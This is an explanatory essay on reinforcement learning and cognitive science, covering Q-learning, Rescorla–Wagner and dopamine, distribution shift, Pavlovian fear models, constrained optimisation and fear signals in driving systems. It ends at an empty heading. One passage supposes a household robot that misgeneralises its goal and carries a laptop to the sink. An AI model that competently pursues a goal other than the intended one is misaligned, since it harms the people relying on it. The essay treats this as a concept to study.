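# Reinforcement learning informed by cognitive science: does it make agents more robust, and does that make them safer?

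## What do agents borrow from human and animal learning, and what is robustness?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Psychologists studied this kind of learning in dogs, cats and rats decades before anyone programmed it, and researchers in the two fields have exchanged ideas ever since. Some algorithms copy mechanisms from animals, such as a separate fear system, the replay of memories, or bodily needs that compete for control of behaviour. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, argue that mechanisms like these offer robust ways to learn without coming to harm. Judging that claim requires knowing how the ordinary algorithm works, which part of it the animal mechanism changes, and what "robust" means.

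### How an agent learns

Researchers call the learner an agent. At each step the agent is in some state (the situation it faces), takes an action, and receives a reward together with a new state. The reward is a single number, negative when the outcome is bad. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule so that it brings in more reward over time, including reward that arrives late. The quantity to maximise is the return:

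G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward counts for about a third as much if it comes ten steps later. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. Many algorithms store a value for each pair of state and action, written Q(s, a).

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1989, is the standard example. After each step the agent computes a prediction error, the gap between the value it expected and the value it now estimates, and moves its stored value a little way towards the new estimate:

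δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ηδ

The state the agent has just reached is s′, the maximum is over the actions available in that state, and the learning rate η sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a household robot is standing in the hallway with a dirty glass and currently values "carry the glass into the kitchen" at 2. Carrying the glass in uses time and battery, which gives a reward of r = −1. In the kitchen, the robot has values for two actions: 5 for putting the glass in the sink, and −20 for sliding it along the worktop, which has ended badly before. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 1.5, and the stored value rises from 2 to 2.15. The −20 doesn't affect the update because Q-learning uses only the highest value available in the kitchen, which amounts to assuming that the robot will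 choose well from then on.

While it is still learning, the robot doesn't always choose the action that looks best. A common rule, called softmax, gives every action some probability but favours those with higher values, and it does so more strongly when a setting called the "temperature" is lower. If two actions have values of 5 and 4, a temperature of 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a temperature of 0.25 about 98%. Choosing the other action is called exploration. The agent needs to explore because the proof that Q-learning arrives at the right values assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A robot that starts with all its values at zero therefore learns about the risk to glasses on the worktop by breaking one.

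### Habits and plans

Q-learning is model-free. The robot stores how much each action has been worth, but not where the action leads. If someone pushes a sofa across the hallway, "go down the hallway" keeps its high value until enough failed attempts lower it. A model-based agent learns which states and rewards follow from each action, and it calculates values by simulating ahead. After one encounter with the sofa, it corrects its model and plans a route through the living room. This approach requires more computation and depends on the model being right.

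Psychologists had argued over much the same contrast in the first half of the twentieth century. Edward Thorndike held that animals attach rewards to actions and repeat the actions that were rewarded. Edward Tolman held that they also learn the layout of their surroundings without any reward, and use it later. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, treat these positions as the behavioural foundation for the distinction between model-free and model-based learning. Psychologists now call the two habit and goal-directed action, and the brain appears to use both and shift control between them. These terms match the two families of algorithm only roughly. Psychologists still dispute whether they describe the same processes, and engineers have built hybrids that belong to neither family, such as Dyna, which trains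 model-free values on experience simulated by a learned model.

### From conditioning to dopamine

The prediction error has a longer history in psychology than in computing. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that such learning happens only when the animal is surprised. In their model, each trial changes the strength of a cue by α(R − V), where R is the food that arrived, V is the amount the animal expected from all the cues present, and α is a learning rate. With R = 1 and α = 0.5, a prediction that starts at zero rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the changes shrink because the error does. The model explains a finding called blocking. If a bell already predicts food perfectly and the experimenter adds a light, the error is zero and the animal learns almost nothing about the light.

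*Learning and Sequential Decision Making* (Barto and colleagues, 1990) points out that the Rescorla–Wagner rule parallels LMS, an algorithm engineers were already using widely in signal processing and pattern classification. The parallel gave psychologists and engineers a shared topic. But the Rescorla–Wagner model treats a trial as one indivisible event. It doesn't account for timing within the trial, or for higher-order conditioning, in which a light that comes before a bell acquires value although food never follows the light directly.

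Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton gave a theoretical basis in 1988, fills both gaps by computing the error from one moment to the next: δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the bell already has value, then moving from light to bell produces a positive error even without food, and the light gains value too. (Q-learning applies the same idea to actions.) The model also made untested predictions about animals. One was that blocking should reverse when the new cue comes earlier than the trained one, and Subramanian and colleagues report that a later experiment on rabbits confirmed this.

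In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague related brief changes in the recorded firing of midbrain dopamine neurons to the temporal-difference error. On this account, an unexpected reward produces a positive signal, a fully predicted reward produces none, and a predicted reward that fails to arrive produces a negative one. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes this finding as a potential neural substrate for temporal-difference learning, which seems about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. Later work has found that dopamine signals are more varied than a single error broadcast to the whole brain.

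Hassabis and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, call neuroscience a rich source of inspiration for new kinds of algorithm. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, takes a more modest view of its influence. He compares two publications by Sutton and Andrew Barto on conditioning, from 1981 and 1990. Both rest on largely the same animal data, but only the later one contains temporal-difference learning. If the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, he argues, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. Instead, it came after the engineering problem had slowly become clearer, so he concludes that animal learning inspired it "only in a fairly weak sense". *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* (2026) similarly traces reinforcement learning to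 control theory and treats the dopamine link as a later convergence.

Gershman's argument from timing is persuasive for this one algorithm, though it doesn't show that Sutton and Barto would have worked on the problem without an interest in animals. He also gives an example in which departing from biology helped. Convolutional networks, image-recognition systems loosely modelled on recordings from visual cortex, are built on the assumption that all the detectors in a layer are shifted copies of one another. The recordings contradicted this from the start, because the regions of the visual field to which individual cells responded ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. The false assumption was very useful because it let the detectors share parameters, which left far fewer to learn.

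Gershman suggests looking for convergence instead of inspiration. When engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists later find evidence of it in the brain, that is a fair clue that the algorithm is on the right track, though such evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to be good. Distributional reinforcement learning, which tracks the whole spread of possible returns instead of their average, is an example. It came out of AI research, and recordings from dopamine neurons in mice later showed a similar pattern.

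### What an algorithm can borrow

An animal mechanism can enter a learning algorithm at three places, which correspond roughly to a scheme that Mahajan and Seymour draw up.

- What the agent optimises. Instead of the average return, it might maximise the average of its worst outcomes, or give some weight to the worst action it could take next. An equal mix of best and worst would turn the 5 in the robot's kitchen into −7.5, and the same trip down the hallway would then lower the stored value.
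- How the agent chooses actions while it learns. A built-in tendency to withdraw from unfamiliar things changes what the robot tries, and leaves the definition of a good outcome alone.
- How the agent represents the world. It might keep a map of which states tend to follow which, or track its own battery charge and damage as part of the state.

Altering an agent's objective leads to different mistakes than altering its exploration. In Mahajan and Seymour's terms, an agent with an altered objective solves an approximate problem correctly, while one with altered exploration applies an approximate solution to the correct problem. If the altered objective is too pessimistic, further learning won't correct it, because the agent is already doing well by that objective. A bias towards withdrawal during exploration can fade as the agent learns, if the designer has arranged for that. Mahajan and Seymour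 note that inherited caution becomes maladaptive when it doesn't update after an environment becomes safer.

Many algorithms have biological names, but the name means little unless a finding about animals determines some detail that engineers could otherwise choose freely. Experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them again, shares its name with replay in the hippocampus. But Subramanian and colleagues cite work showing that hippocampal replay tends to follow the order that a learned model of the world would predict, whereas the usual algorithm uses experience as it was recorded.

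A stronger case involves a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, which measures how unpredictable a situation has been. In 2013, Clement Gehring and Doina Precup, working as engineers, used such an average to adjust the value of each action so that the agent preferred predictable parts of its environment. Mahajan and colleagues took a closely related quantity, called associability, from research on animal conditioning and used it to set how strongly a separate fear system influences behaviour. The two designs compute nearly the same number, but the animal research informs the choice of what that number controls. An experimenter can test this choice by building the agent both ways and comparing the results. If an arbitrary choice does equally well, the biology has contributed only an interpretation of the algorithm.

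### Robust to what?

A robust agent keeps its performance when conditions differ from those it trained in. Authors often leave the conditions vague, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the scope of many robustness claims is unclear as a result. They break one step of interaction into five parts, each with its own probability distribution:

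p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The symbol o stands for what the agent observes, which may be an incomplete or distorted version of the state. A distribution shift occurs when the mechanism behind at least one of the parts changes.

| What changes | Example for a household robot |
|---|---|
| Initial states, p(s) at the start of a task | The robot trained from its dock in a tidy kitchen and now starts in a bedroom with clothes on the floor |
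| Observations, p(o given s) | Grease on the lens makes a familiar room look blurred |
| Execution of the policy, p(a given s, o) | The maker moves the same trained network to a cheaper chip with coarser arithmetic, and some choices come out differently |
| Dynamics, p(s′ given s, a) | Someone has waxed the floor, and the usual push of the wheels carries the robot further |
| Reward, p(r given s, a, s′) | The owners now mind a scratched table more than a slow job |

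A change in what the agent experiences does not by itself count as a shift. If the robot learns a better route through rooms it used to avoid, its data look different, but no mechanism has changed. Some real shifts are invisible at first. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that used to start on the left 70% of the time. It now starts on the right 70% of the time, and its camera has become mirrored. The images arrive in the same proportions as before, so nothing looks wrong until the agent moves.

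What a test measures also depends on when the change happens. If it happens between training and deployment, the test measures how well the policy copes without further learning. A change that happens while the agent is still learning can also be used to test how fast the agent recovers. An agent may cope well at first but recover slowly, or the reverse.

Wibowo and colleagues tested whether the source of the shift matters by training three standard algorithms, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), A2C and PPO, to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. At episode 250 they changed one of the five parts, then continued training for another 150 episodes. DQN's mean success rate over all 400 episodes was 0.687 with no shift, 0.616 when the obstacles began to move, and 0.479 when the agent's field of view was displaced by one cell in each direction. The first 250 episodes were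 the same in every condition, so the displaced view lowered the success rate over the last 150 by about 55 percentage points on average.

The order of difficulty was different for PPO. Moving obstacles lowered its score most, and it recovered little, while the slipped view caused only a small decline. The ranking of the algorithms shouldn't carry much weight, because there were only five runs per condition in one toy environment, and nobody can say whether displacing the view by one cell is a "bigger" change than moving an obstacle. The result does show that an agent can score well under one shift and badly under another, as published robustness benchmarks also suggest. Anyone claiming robustness therefore needs to specify what changed, when and by how much.

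### Robust, careful, or after the right thing

Robustness is different from safe exploration, which Mahajan and Seymour describe as acting cautiously in an uncertain environment to gather information while avoiding outside threats. An agent can have either one without the other. A robot that breaks ten thousand glasses in a simulator may go on to carry real ones well in any kitchen, which would make it robust even though it explored carelessly. Another robot may learn at home and break only two glasses in its first month because it rarely lifts anything unfamiliar, then drop whatever it is holding the first time someone waxes the floor. Experiments therefore have to measure harm during learning separately from performance after a change.

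Neither measurement shows whether the agent has the goal its designers intended. Suppose that in every training home the dining table held only dirty dishes after a meal, and the robot was rewarded for putting dishes in the sink. It would have earned the same reward whether it learned to move dishes or to move everything on the table. In a new home where someone leaves a laptop on the table, a robot that learned to move everything will skilfully carry the laptop to the sink. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

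A robustness test that counts clean dishes would show a lower return in the new home, but nobody could tell this robot from a clumsy one by the return alone. A test that counts cleared tables would show no problem. Making the robot more robust to greasy lenses and waxed floors would make it more reliable at getting the laptop to the sink.

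## Does a separate fear system make exploration safer?

The household robot that learns about glasses by breaking one records only the return it expects. A breakage counts as a negative reward, which is added to whatever rewards the robot receives afterwards. Suppose it scorches its arm on an open oven door, for a reward of -0.5, and then receives 1 for delivering a plate. Without discounting, the route past the oven has a return of 0.5, the same as a harmless route with a reward of 0.5. Adding rewards this way works as long as later ones can make up for the damage, but it fails if the scorches add up until the arm stops working, because the robot then receives no more rewards.

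A rat pressing a lever for food slows down when a signal for electric shock comes on, even though pressing the lever doesn't cause the shock. Psychologists attribute this to two ways of learning. An instrumental system learns which actions bring reward or avoid punishment. A Pavlovian system ties a situation to a built-in response, such as withdrawal, whether or not the response helps. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a learning agent with both systems and asked whether the Pavlovian fear system lets it explore with less harm.

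### How the Pavlovian avoidance model works

The instrumental half of the agent is ordinary Q-learning, and the rewards it learns from include the punishments. The Pavlovian half receives only the punishments. It turns each reward R into a pain signal p = −min(R, 0), so a reward of −0.5 becomes a pain of 0.5, and a reward of +1 becomes 0. From these signals it learns a fear value for each state, which is the discounted sum of pain to expect from there on:

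V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α(p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s))

Rewards do not enter this equation, so no reward for a delivery, however large, can make the oven less frightening. Mahajan and colleagues call the resulting memory "un-erasable", but that is true only of erasure by reward. Harmless visits do weaken it, though a frightened agent makes few of them. If the oven has cooled and nothing nearby hurts, a fear value of 0.5 falls to 0.45 after one visit with α = 0.1, and to about 0.17 after ten.

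To choose an action, the agent gives each one a score and passes the scores through softmax:

- withdrawal: (1 − ω) · Q(s, a) + ω · V_p(s)
- any other action: (1 − ω) · Q(s, a)

The weight ω ranges from 0, where the agent is a plain Q-learner, to 1, where it ignores everything it has learned about actions and relies only on its fear.

Mahajan and colleagues wanted fear to be strong while the agent doesn't yet know what will happen, and to fade as it finds out. They therefore set ω by associability, which John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall introduced in 1980 to explain why animals attend more to cues whose consequences have surprised them. The agent updates this running average of surprise, Ω, after each instrumental prediction error δ:

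Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α)Ω + α_Ω α|δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

In the main simulation α is 0.1 and α_Ω is 0.6, so the average moves 6% of the way towards each new error. The scaling factor κ is 6.5, so an average error of 0.1 gives ω = 0.65, one of 0.02 gives ω = 0.13, and any average above about 0.15 gives fear its full weight.

Suppose the robot assigns a value of 0.6 to going past the oven and 0.4 to backing away, and a fear value of 0.3 to standing there. Early on, when the weight on fear, ω, is 0.65, going past scores 0.21 and backing away scores 0.335, so at a softmax temperature of 0.1 the robot backs away about 78% of the time. Later, when ω is 0.13, the scores are 0.522 and 0.387, and at the same temperature the robot goes past about 79% of the time. Its behavior changes only because ω is lower, since the values of the two actions stay the same.

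### Less pain, more steps

In the main simulation, an agent starts in the top-right corner of a grid and looks for a goal worth +1 in the bottom-left corner. Some squares cause pain (−0.1 each), and one move in ten slips sideways. Mahajan and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, repeated this ten times, and measured safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps.

When they held the fear weight ω fixed, agents with higher weights, up to 0.5, suffered less pain but took more steps, which they call the trade-off between safety and efficiency. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both pain and steps. An episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, so an agent too frightened to find it keeps wandering and slipping onto painful squares. The scoring rule probably contributes too, because it multiplies the instrumental values by 1 − ω. At ω = 0.9, this shrinks the differences between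 them tenfold, which has the same effect on the choice among non-withdrawal actions as raising the temperature tenfold.

The agent with a flexible weight, ω, received almost as little pain as the one with ω fixed at 0.5, and it took far fewer steps. Its ω fell as it learned, but only to 0.42, because its moves kept slipping sideways and a running average of errors can't distinguish unpredictable events from things the agent hasn't learned yet.

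Mahajan and colleagues gave the flexible agent an advantage by searching for good values of κ and α_Ω in each environment, scoring them on the same pain and steps they then used to compare the agents. The main comparison, by contrast, includes only three fixed weights (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). They therefore claim only that some setting eases the trade-off, which they call a modest claim. The fearful agents also began with knowledge that the plain Q-learner lacked. They had learned their withdrawal actions in earlier training on the same grid, with punishments only, and the totals for the 1,000 episodes exclude any pain from that training. Mahajan and colleagues treat this training as a stand-in for evolution. For a robot, it would be like learning the hazards of one particular kitchen in advance.

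In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) found that nearby values of the two parameters gave similar results, which is some reassurance about the tuning. When he moved the goal to a different corner at episode 500, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while the agent fixed at 0.5 kept its old behavior and learned only weak values for the route to the new goal. Three other grids, one with a moving predator that ends the episode, each had their own best fixed weight. A flexible weight could do well in all three, though again with settings chosen for each grid.

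A T-shaped maze shows how constant fear can keep an agent from learning about a larger reward. The left arm ends in a reward of 0.1 and the right arm in a reward of 1, but even the safest path to the right brings 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm is only marginally better, and the plain Q-learner visited the two about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear increased, the value of the larger reward spread less far back along the right-hand path, because agents that turn back early don't learn what is at the end.

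Mahajan and colleagues see this as a soft upper limit on losses. Going left is a slight mistake by the agent's own rewards, but it is sensible if the pain stands for damage that no reward can repair. The maze can't show which description fits, because even a great deal of pain leaves the agent working as well as before.

A simpler agent might do equally well, such as a Q-learning agent with every punishment tripled. Mahajan and colleagues concede that an instrumental system with higher sensitivity to punishment could behave similarly, and they don't argue that a separate fear system is necessary. They favor one partly because the brain circuits for Pavlovian fear are well known and those for punishment sensitivity are not. They don't report a direct comparison of the two agents, which an engineer would want to see.

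### What people did with the jellyfish

To look for flexible fear in humans, Mahajan and colleagues put 28 healthy volunteers in a virtual-reality headset with an electrode on one hand. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours, and the participant either touched it or pulled back. Touching was the right response to one colour, and pulling back was the right response to another. The right response still brought a painful shock 20% of the time, and the wrong one 80%. In the first half of the experiment, the other two colours brought a shock on 50% of trials whatever the participant did. In the second half, these colours also had a right response. If uncertainty drives fear, people should wrongly pull back more often in the first half than in the second.

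Participants received an average of 89 shocks, compared with 120 expected from random responses and about 66 from perfect ones. Direct measures of a withdrawal bias in choices and reaction times were not statistically significant. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to noise, because their measures couldn't distinguish fearful withdrawal from simply trying the other option.

The support for the theory comes from comparing four models of the participants' behaviour. The model with a flexible ω scored best on an estimate of how well each model predicts data left out of the fitting, both for choices alone and for choices with reaction times. However, the largest improvement came from adding a constant bias unrelated to learned fear, which in most participants favoured touching the jellyfish. The next largest came from letting ω vary instead of keeping it fixed.

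These data favour a withdrawal bias that weakened during the session, but they don't establish that falling uncertainty weakened it. Uncertainty only fell in this experiment, so anything else that wears off over 240 trials, such as nervousness about the equipment, could also have weakened the bias. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would include cues that become less certain. The experiment also didn't test whether flexible fear keeps people safer. Mahajan and colleagues recorded skin conductance, muscle activity and brain waves, which might have shown fear more directly, but the participants' movements corrupted the recordings. In a smaller study in the thesis, 16 people walked through a virtual maze with three routes, and Mahajan compared the shocks they received with the steps they took to look for the same trade-off. He warns that the result reflects the layout of that maze.

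### Other ways to make an agent wary

Gehring and Precup's controllability bonus needs no fear system. Mahajan and Seymour give its rule as:

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − η_c(|δ| + C(s, a))

C settles at minus the average absolute error for that action, and the agent chooses by Q(s, a) + κC(s, a). Suppose two routes to the kitchen both have a Q of 2, with average errors of 0.1 and 0.5. With κ = 1 they score 1.9 and 1.5, so the robot prefers the more predictable one. It would prefer that route even if every surprise on the other had been pleasant, because the absolute value discards the sign. In the Pavlovian model, pleasant surprises also raise ω, but a place with no expected pain has a fear value of 0, so it doesn't make withdrawal more attractive. The word "controllability" also overstates what C measures, since a route on which the wheels always spin uselessly is perfectly predictable and would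 get the best possible C.

Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed intrinsic fear in 2016 to deal with forgetting. Once a Q-learner with a neural network has learned to avoid an accident, it stops getting examples of that accident, and its estimates can drift until it has the accident again. Their method trains a second network to estimate how likely the agent is to be within a few steps of a catastrophe, and subtracts a multiple of that estimate from the Q-learning target. Fear therefore changes the learned values, whereas in the Pavlovian model it changes only which actions the agent tries. Someone has to specify in advance which outcomes count as catastrophes, and the agent has to experience a few before the second network can learn to predict them.

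MaxPain, which Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour introduced in 2017, divides the agent more evenly, with one set of action values for reward and another for pain. The pain side can therefore learn which actions hurt instead of always favouring withdrawal. Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe extended the design with deep neural networks and a rule that weights the two policies according to the agent's state. They tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, which had to navigate mazes using a laser scanner and camera images. According to Mahajan and Seymour, learning to avoid pain early helped the robot reach its goal later. Caution may therefore not always slow a robot down, at least when it would otherwise spend much of its training hitting walls.

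### Is fear more than a limit on costs?

Engineers have their own way to stop rewards from paying for injuries. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the setting used so far, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a separate cost c and a budget d, and asks for the policy that solves:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

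The designer might allow the robot one broken glass a month on average. Extra deliveries then don't buy it a second breakage.

A common way to solve the problem, called Lagrangian relaxation, is to subtract λ × (cost − d) from the return and adjust λ during learning. While the robot exceeds its budget, λ rises, so each breakage counts for more, and λ falls when the robot is under budget. At any moment the agent is again trading glasses for deliveries at a rate of λ, but the rate keeps changing until the limit holds. The limit applies to the average result of the finished policy, so the robot may break many glasses while λ is still changing, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to explore safely.

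Mahajan and Seymour suggest that the Pavlovian fear system can be read as a soft, biological approximation to such a constraint. The comparison is useful, but the fear system has no budget, and its weight follows surprise. An agent that is repeatedly hurt in exactly the way it expects has small prediction errors, so ω falls and the fear system loses influence, however much pain accumulates. A Lagrangian agent over its budget would instead become steadily more cautious. However, the fear system can respond after one painful surprise, long before anyone could estimate an average monthly cost.

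Other safeguards also make learning less efficient. Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical work showing that stricter limits in constrained Markov decision processes slow down the learning of rewards, and a related proof for risk-sensitive agents. Slower learning is therefore a poor argument against fear in particular. A fear system also has to be compared with an ordinary constraint, because an agent with no protection is easier to beat.

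### Fear signals in self-driving systems

Several driving systems include something their designers call fear. In FNI-RL (fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning; He and colleagues, 2023), one agent drives to maximize reward while keeping its total fear under a limit, and an adversary tries to maximize that fear. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brain-SAD* that fear in FNI-RL is a fixed function of the current state. Mathematically, FNI-RL is a constrained Markov decision process with fear as the cost. The success rates for FNI-RL given below come from teams presenting competing systems.

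Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use a similar constraint in a system called SAGE but make fear a forecast. A group of neural networks predicts the next state and the probability ĉ of a safety violation, together with an uncertainty σ̂. Fear is then a weighted average:

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

Lagrangian relaxation keeps the average of F below a chosen level. This is a standard method, but fear provides the signal before an accident happens. Hu and colleagues intend σ̂ to measure uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. However, they define it as the average of the spreads that each network predicts, which leaves out how far the networks disagree with one another. That disagreement would be a better sign of missing knowledge. Like associability, σ̂ may be high simply because outcomes are random.

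The policies were tested on 100 driving scenes held out from training, taken from data recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. In one condition the other vehicles behaved as recorded, and in the second an algorithm made them drive more dangerously. SAC and TD3 are standard algorithms with no separate fear signal.

| System | Success, recorded traffic | Collisions, recorded traffic | Success, dangerous traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic |
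|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| TD3 | 73.4% | 20.6% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% |

Both systems with a fear signal did much better than the standard algorithms, but fear was not the only difference. In the task's reward, a collision subtracted 1, as much as one unit of forward progress added, although a crash that ended the run also lost the reward for any further progress. SAGE assigns violations its own large negative value, set so that no unsafe run can score higher than a safe one. SAC with a larger collision penalty would have been a fairer comparison. SAGE also switches to an expert policy whenever fear passes a threshold, and it learns by imitating the expert. The threshold drops when the networks have been predicting badly, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar surroundings.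 Hu and colleagues do not report a version of SAGE that has the expert but no fear signal.

Trials with a real wheeled robot give some idea of how much the expert contributes. Across four indoor courses with 20 runs each, SAC reached the goal in 47 of 80 runs and SAGE in all 80. HG-DAgger, which also learns from expert interventions but has no fear signal, succeeded in 70, so it achieved most of SAGE's improvement over SAC.

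The expert matters even more in a simulated test where Hu and colleagues switched the car to a new route after 1,000 episodes. SAC and FNI-RL both got worse after the switch, while SAGE lost less performance and recovered faster. But SAGE's expert during this period was a policy already trained on the new route. The result shows that the system can detect trouble and use help, but not that fear alone would have been enough on an unfamiliar road, where such an expert may not exist.

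Rong and colleagues' system, Brain-SAD, ties fear more closely to an action's consequences. It predicts how the traffic around the car might develop and derives a fear signal from the predicted collisions and uncertainty. When fear is mild, a long-term policy maximises reward under a limit on predicted fear. When fear is strong, an emergency policy takes over and replaces a risky action with the nearest one that meets the braking demands of the surrounding vehicles. Rong and colleagues compared Brain-SAD with 14 other systems, which they reran in a traffic simulator.

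At an intersection with one vehicle turning suddenly from the side, Brain-SAD succeeded in 97.56% of episodes, compared with 97.29% for the best competitor and 96.67% for FNI-RL. At a busier intersection, Brain-SAD succeeded in 97.11%, the best competitor in 96.67% and FNI-RL in 93.48%. Each figure is an average over three rounds of 150 episodes, so Brain-SAD's lead over the best competitor at the busier intersection was about two episodes in 450. Brain-SAD also had the shortest completion times at both intersections.

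Removing parts of the system gives clearer results. At the first of these intersections, the long-term policy on its own succeeded in 97.33% of episodes with its fear cost and 93.56% without it. The emergency policy on its own succeeded in 93.33% with its fear-based boundary and 82.00% without it. The constraints evidently help. But none of the 14 competitors was a plain Lagrangian method with a standard collision cost, so the experiments can't show whether the more elaborate fear signal works better than that simpler method. An engineer could calculate at least the emergency policy's braking limit without drawing on research about the amygdala.

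The fear system didn't make the car keep its distance from other vehicles, either. At the first intersection, its median time to collision (how long it would take to hit a neighbouring vehicle if both kept the same speed and direction) was 1.00 seconds, compared with 1.71 for the best system on that measure. Rong and colleagues describe its driving as "somewhat aggressive".

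## Does weighing bad outcomes more heavily protect an agent?

A fear system works alongside the part of an agent that learns ordinary values. A designer can instead make those ordinary values more pessimistic, either by changing how strongly the agent learns from bad outcomes or by changing what it tries to maximise.

### Learning more from bad surprises

The simplest version uses two learning rates. The agent corrects its value at the rate α⁺ when an outcome is better than expected and at the rate α⁻ when it is worse:

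V ← V + α⁺δ if δ ≥ 0

V ← V + α⁻δ if δ < 0

Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 at even odds. Half the time the value rises by α⁺(1 − V), and half the time it falls by α⁻V. It stops drifting when these balance:

α⁺(1 − V) = α⁻V, so V = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

With equal learning rates, the agent values the gamble at 0.5, its true average. With rates of 0.1 for positive prediction errors and 0.3 for negative ones, it values the gamble at 0.25. A certain reward of 0.5 keeps its full value under either setting, because the errors disappear once the agent has learned it. The agent with these unequal rates therefore prefers a certain reward to a gamble with the same average.

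*Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (Niv, Edlund and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people learn this way. Sixteen volunteers lay in a brain scanner and chose between coloured slot machines. One machine always paid 20 cents, and another paid 0 or 40 cents at even odds. The volunteers had to learn the payoffs by playing. Most came to prefer the machine that always paid 20 cents.

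An ordinary learner can develop the same preference by accident. If it tries the risky machine, wins nothing and lowers its estimate of that machine's value from 20 to 10, it will tend to avoid the machine and so won't discover that 10 is too low. Niv and colleagues reduced this effect by including trials with only one machine on offer. They then compared ordinary learning with two alternatives. One allowed 40 cents to feel worth more or less than twice 20 cents, and the other used two learning rates. Adding a second learning rate significantly improved the fit for 14 of the 16 volunteers, compared with only 6 for the other alternative.

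The brain scans also gave some support. Niv and colleagues used activity in the nucleus accumbens, where the signal follows prediction errors, to estimate how highly each volunteer valued the two machines. Volunteers who chose the sure machine more often also showed a stronger signal for it relative to the risky one, with a correlation of 0.60. However, the sample was small for a correlation between people, and the correlation for the left side of the brain alone was 0.44, which was not significant. The signal at the moment of payment also did not show the expected asymmetry between good and bad surprises. The unequal weighting may happen later, when the error changes the stored value.

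Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier had published the rule as an engineering method in 2002, so the brain data supported an existing algorithm. The experiment also couldn't show that unequal learning protects anyone, because both machines paid the same on average.

### From one pessimist to a whole distribution

Suppose an agent has nine learners, with α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻) running from 0.1 to 0.9. For the reward of 0 or 1, they settle at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For a certain reward of 0.5, all nine settle at 0.5. An ordinary value would be 0.5 in both situations, but the spread of the nine learners is different. With enough learners, we can work out the whole distribution of rewards from the values they settle at.

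Engineers arrived at learning distributions by a different route. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average return in the learning rule with the random return Z:

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(s′, a′)

The equals sign here means the two sides have the same distribution. Their algorithm divides the range of possible returns into bins and learns a probability for each. It scored considerably higher on Atari video games than the same kind of agent trained on average returns. They trace the mathematics to work from the 1970s and 1980s.

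In 2020, three years after this algorithm appeared, Will Dabney and other colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice behave like the nine learners. The neurons differed in how large a reward had to be before it counted as better than expected. Neurons that needed a larger reward also responded more strongly to good surprises relative to bad ones, as expected from the unequal rates. Timothy Muller and colleagues found a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex (*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, 2024). They also found that neurons differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors, which tests the mechanism more directly. *Learning to Play* (2026) still treats it as a hypothesis that the brain represents future rewards as a distribution.

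Learning a distribution doesn't make an agent cautious, because Bellemare and colleagues still have it choose the action with the highest average. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a coin flip between roughly +1 and −1 that is very slightly better on average. A tiny error in the estimates switches the agent from one to the other, which hardly changes the average but completely changes the risk. They use this case to show that the learned distributions may fail to settle even though the averages do.

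They also stress that the distribution describes randomness in the environment, not the agent's uncertainty about that environment. A robot that has carried three stacks of plates without an accident may learn a distribution that contains no accidents.

### The worst fifth of outcomes

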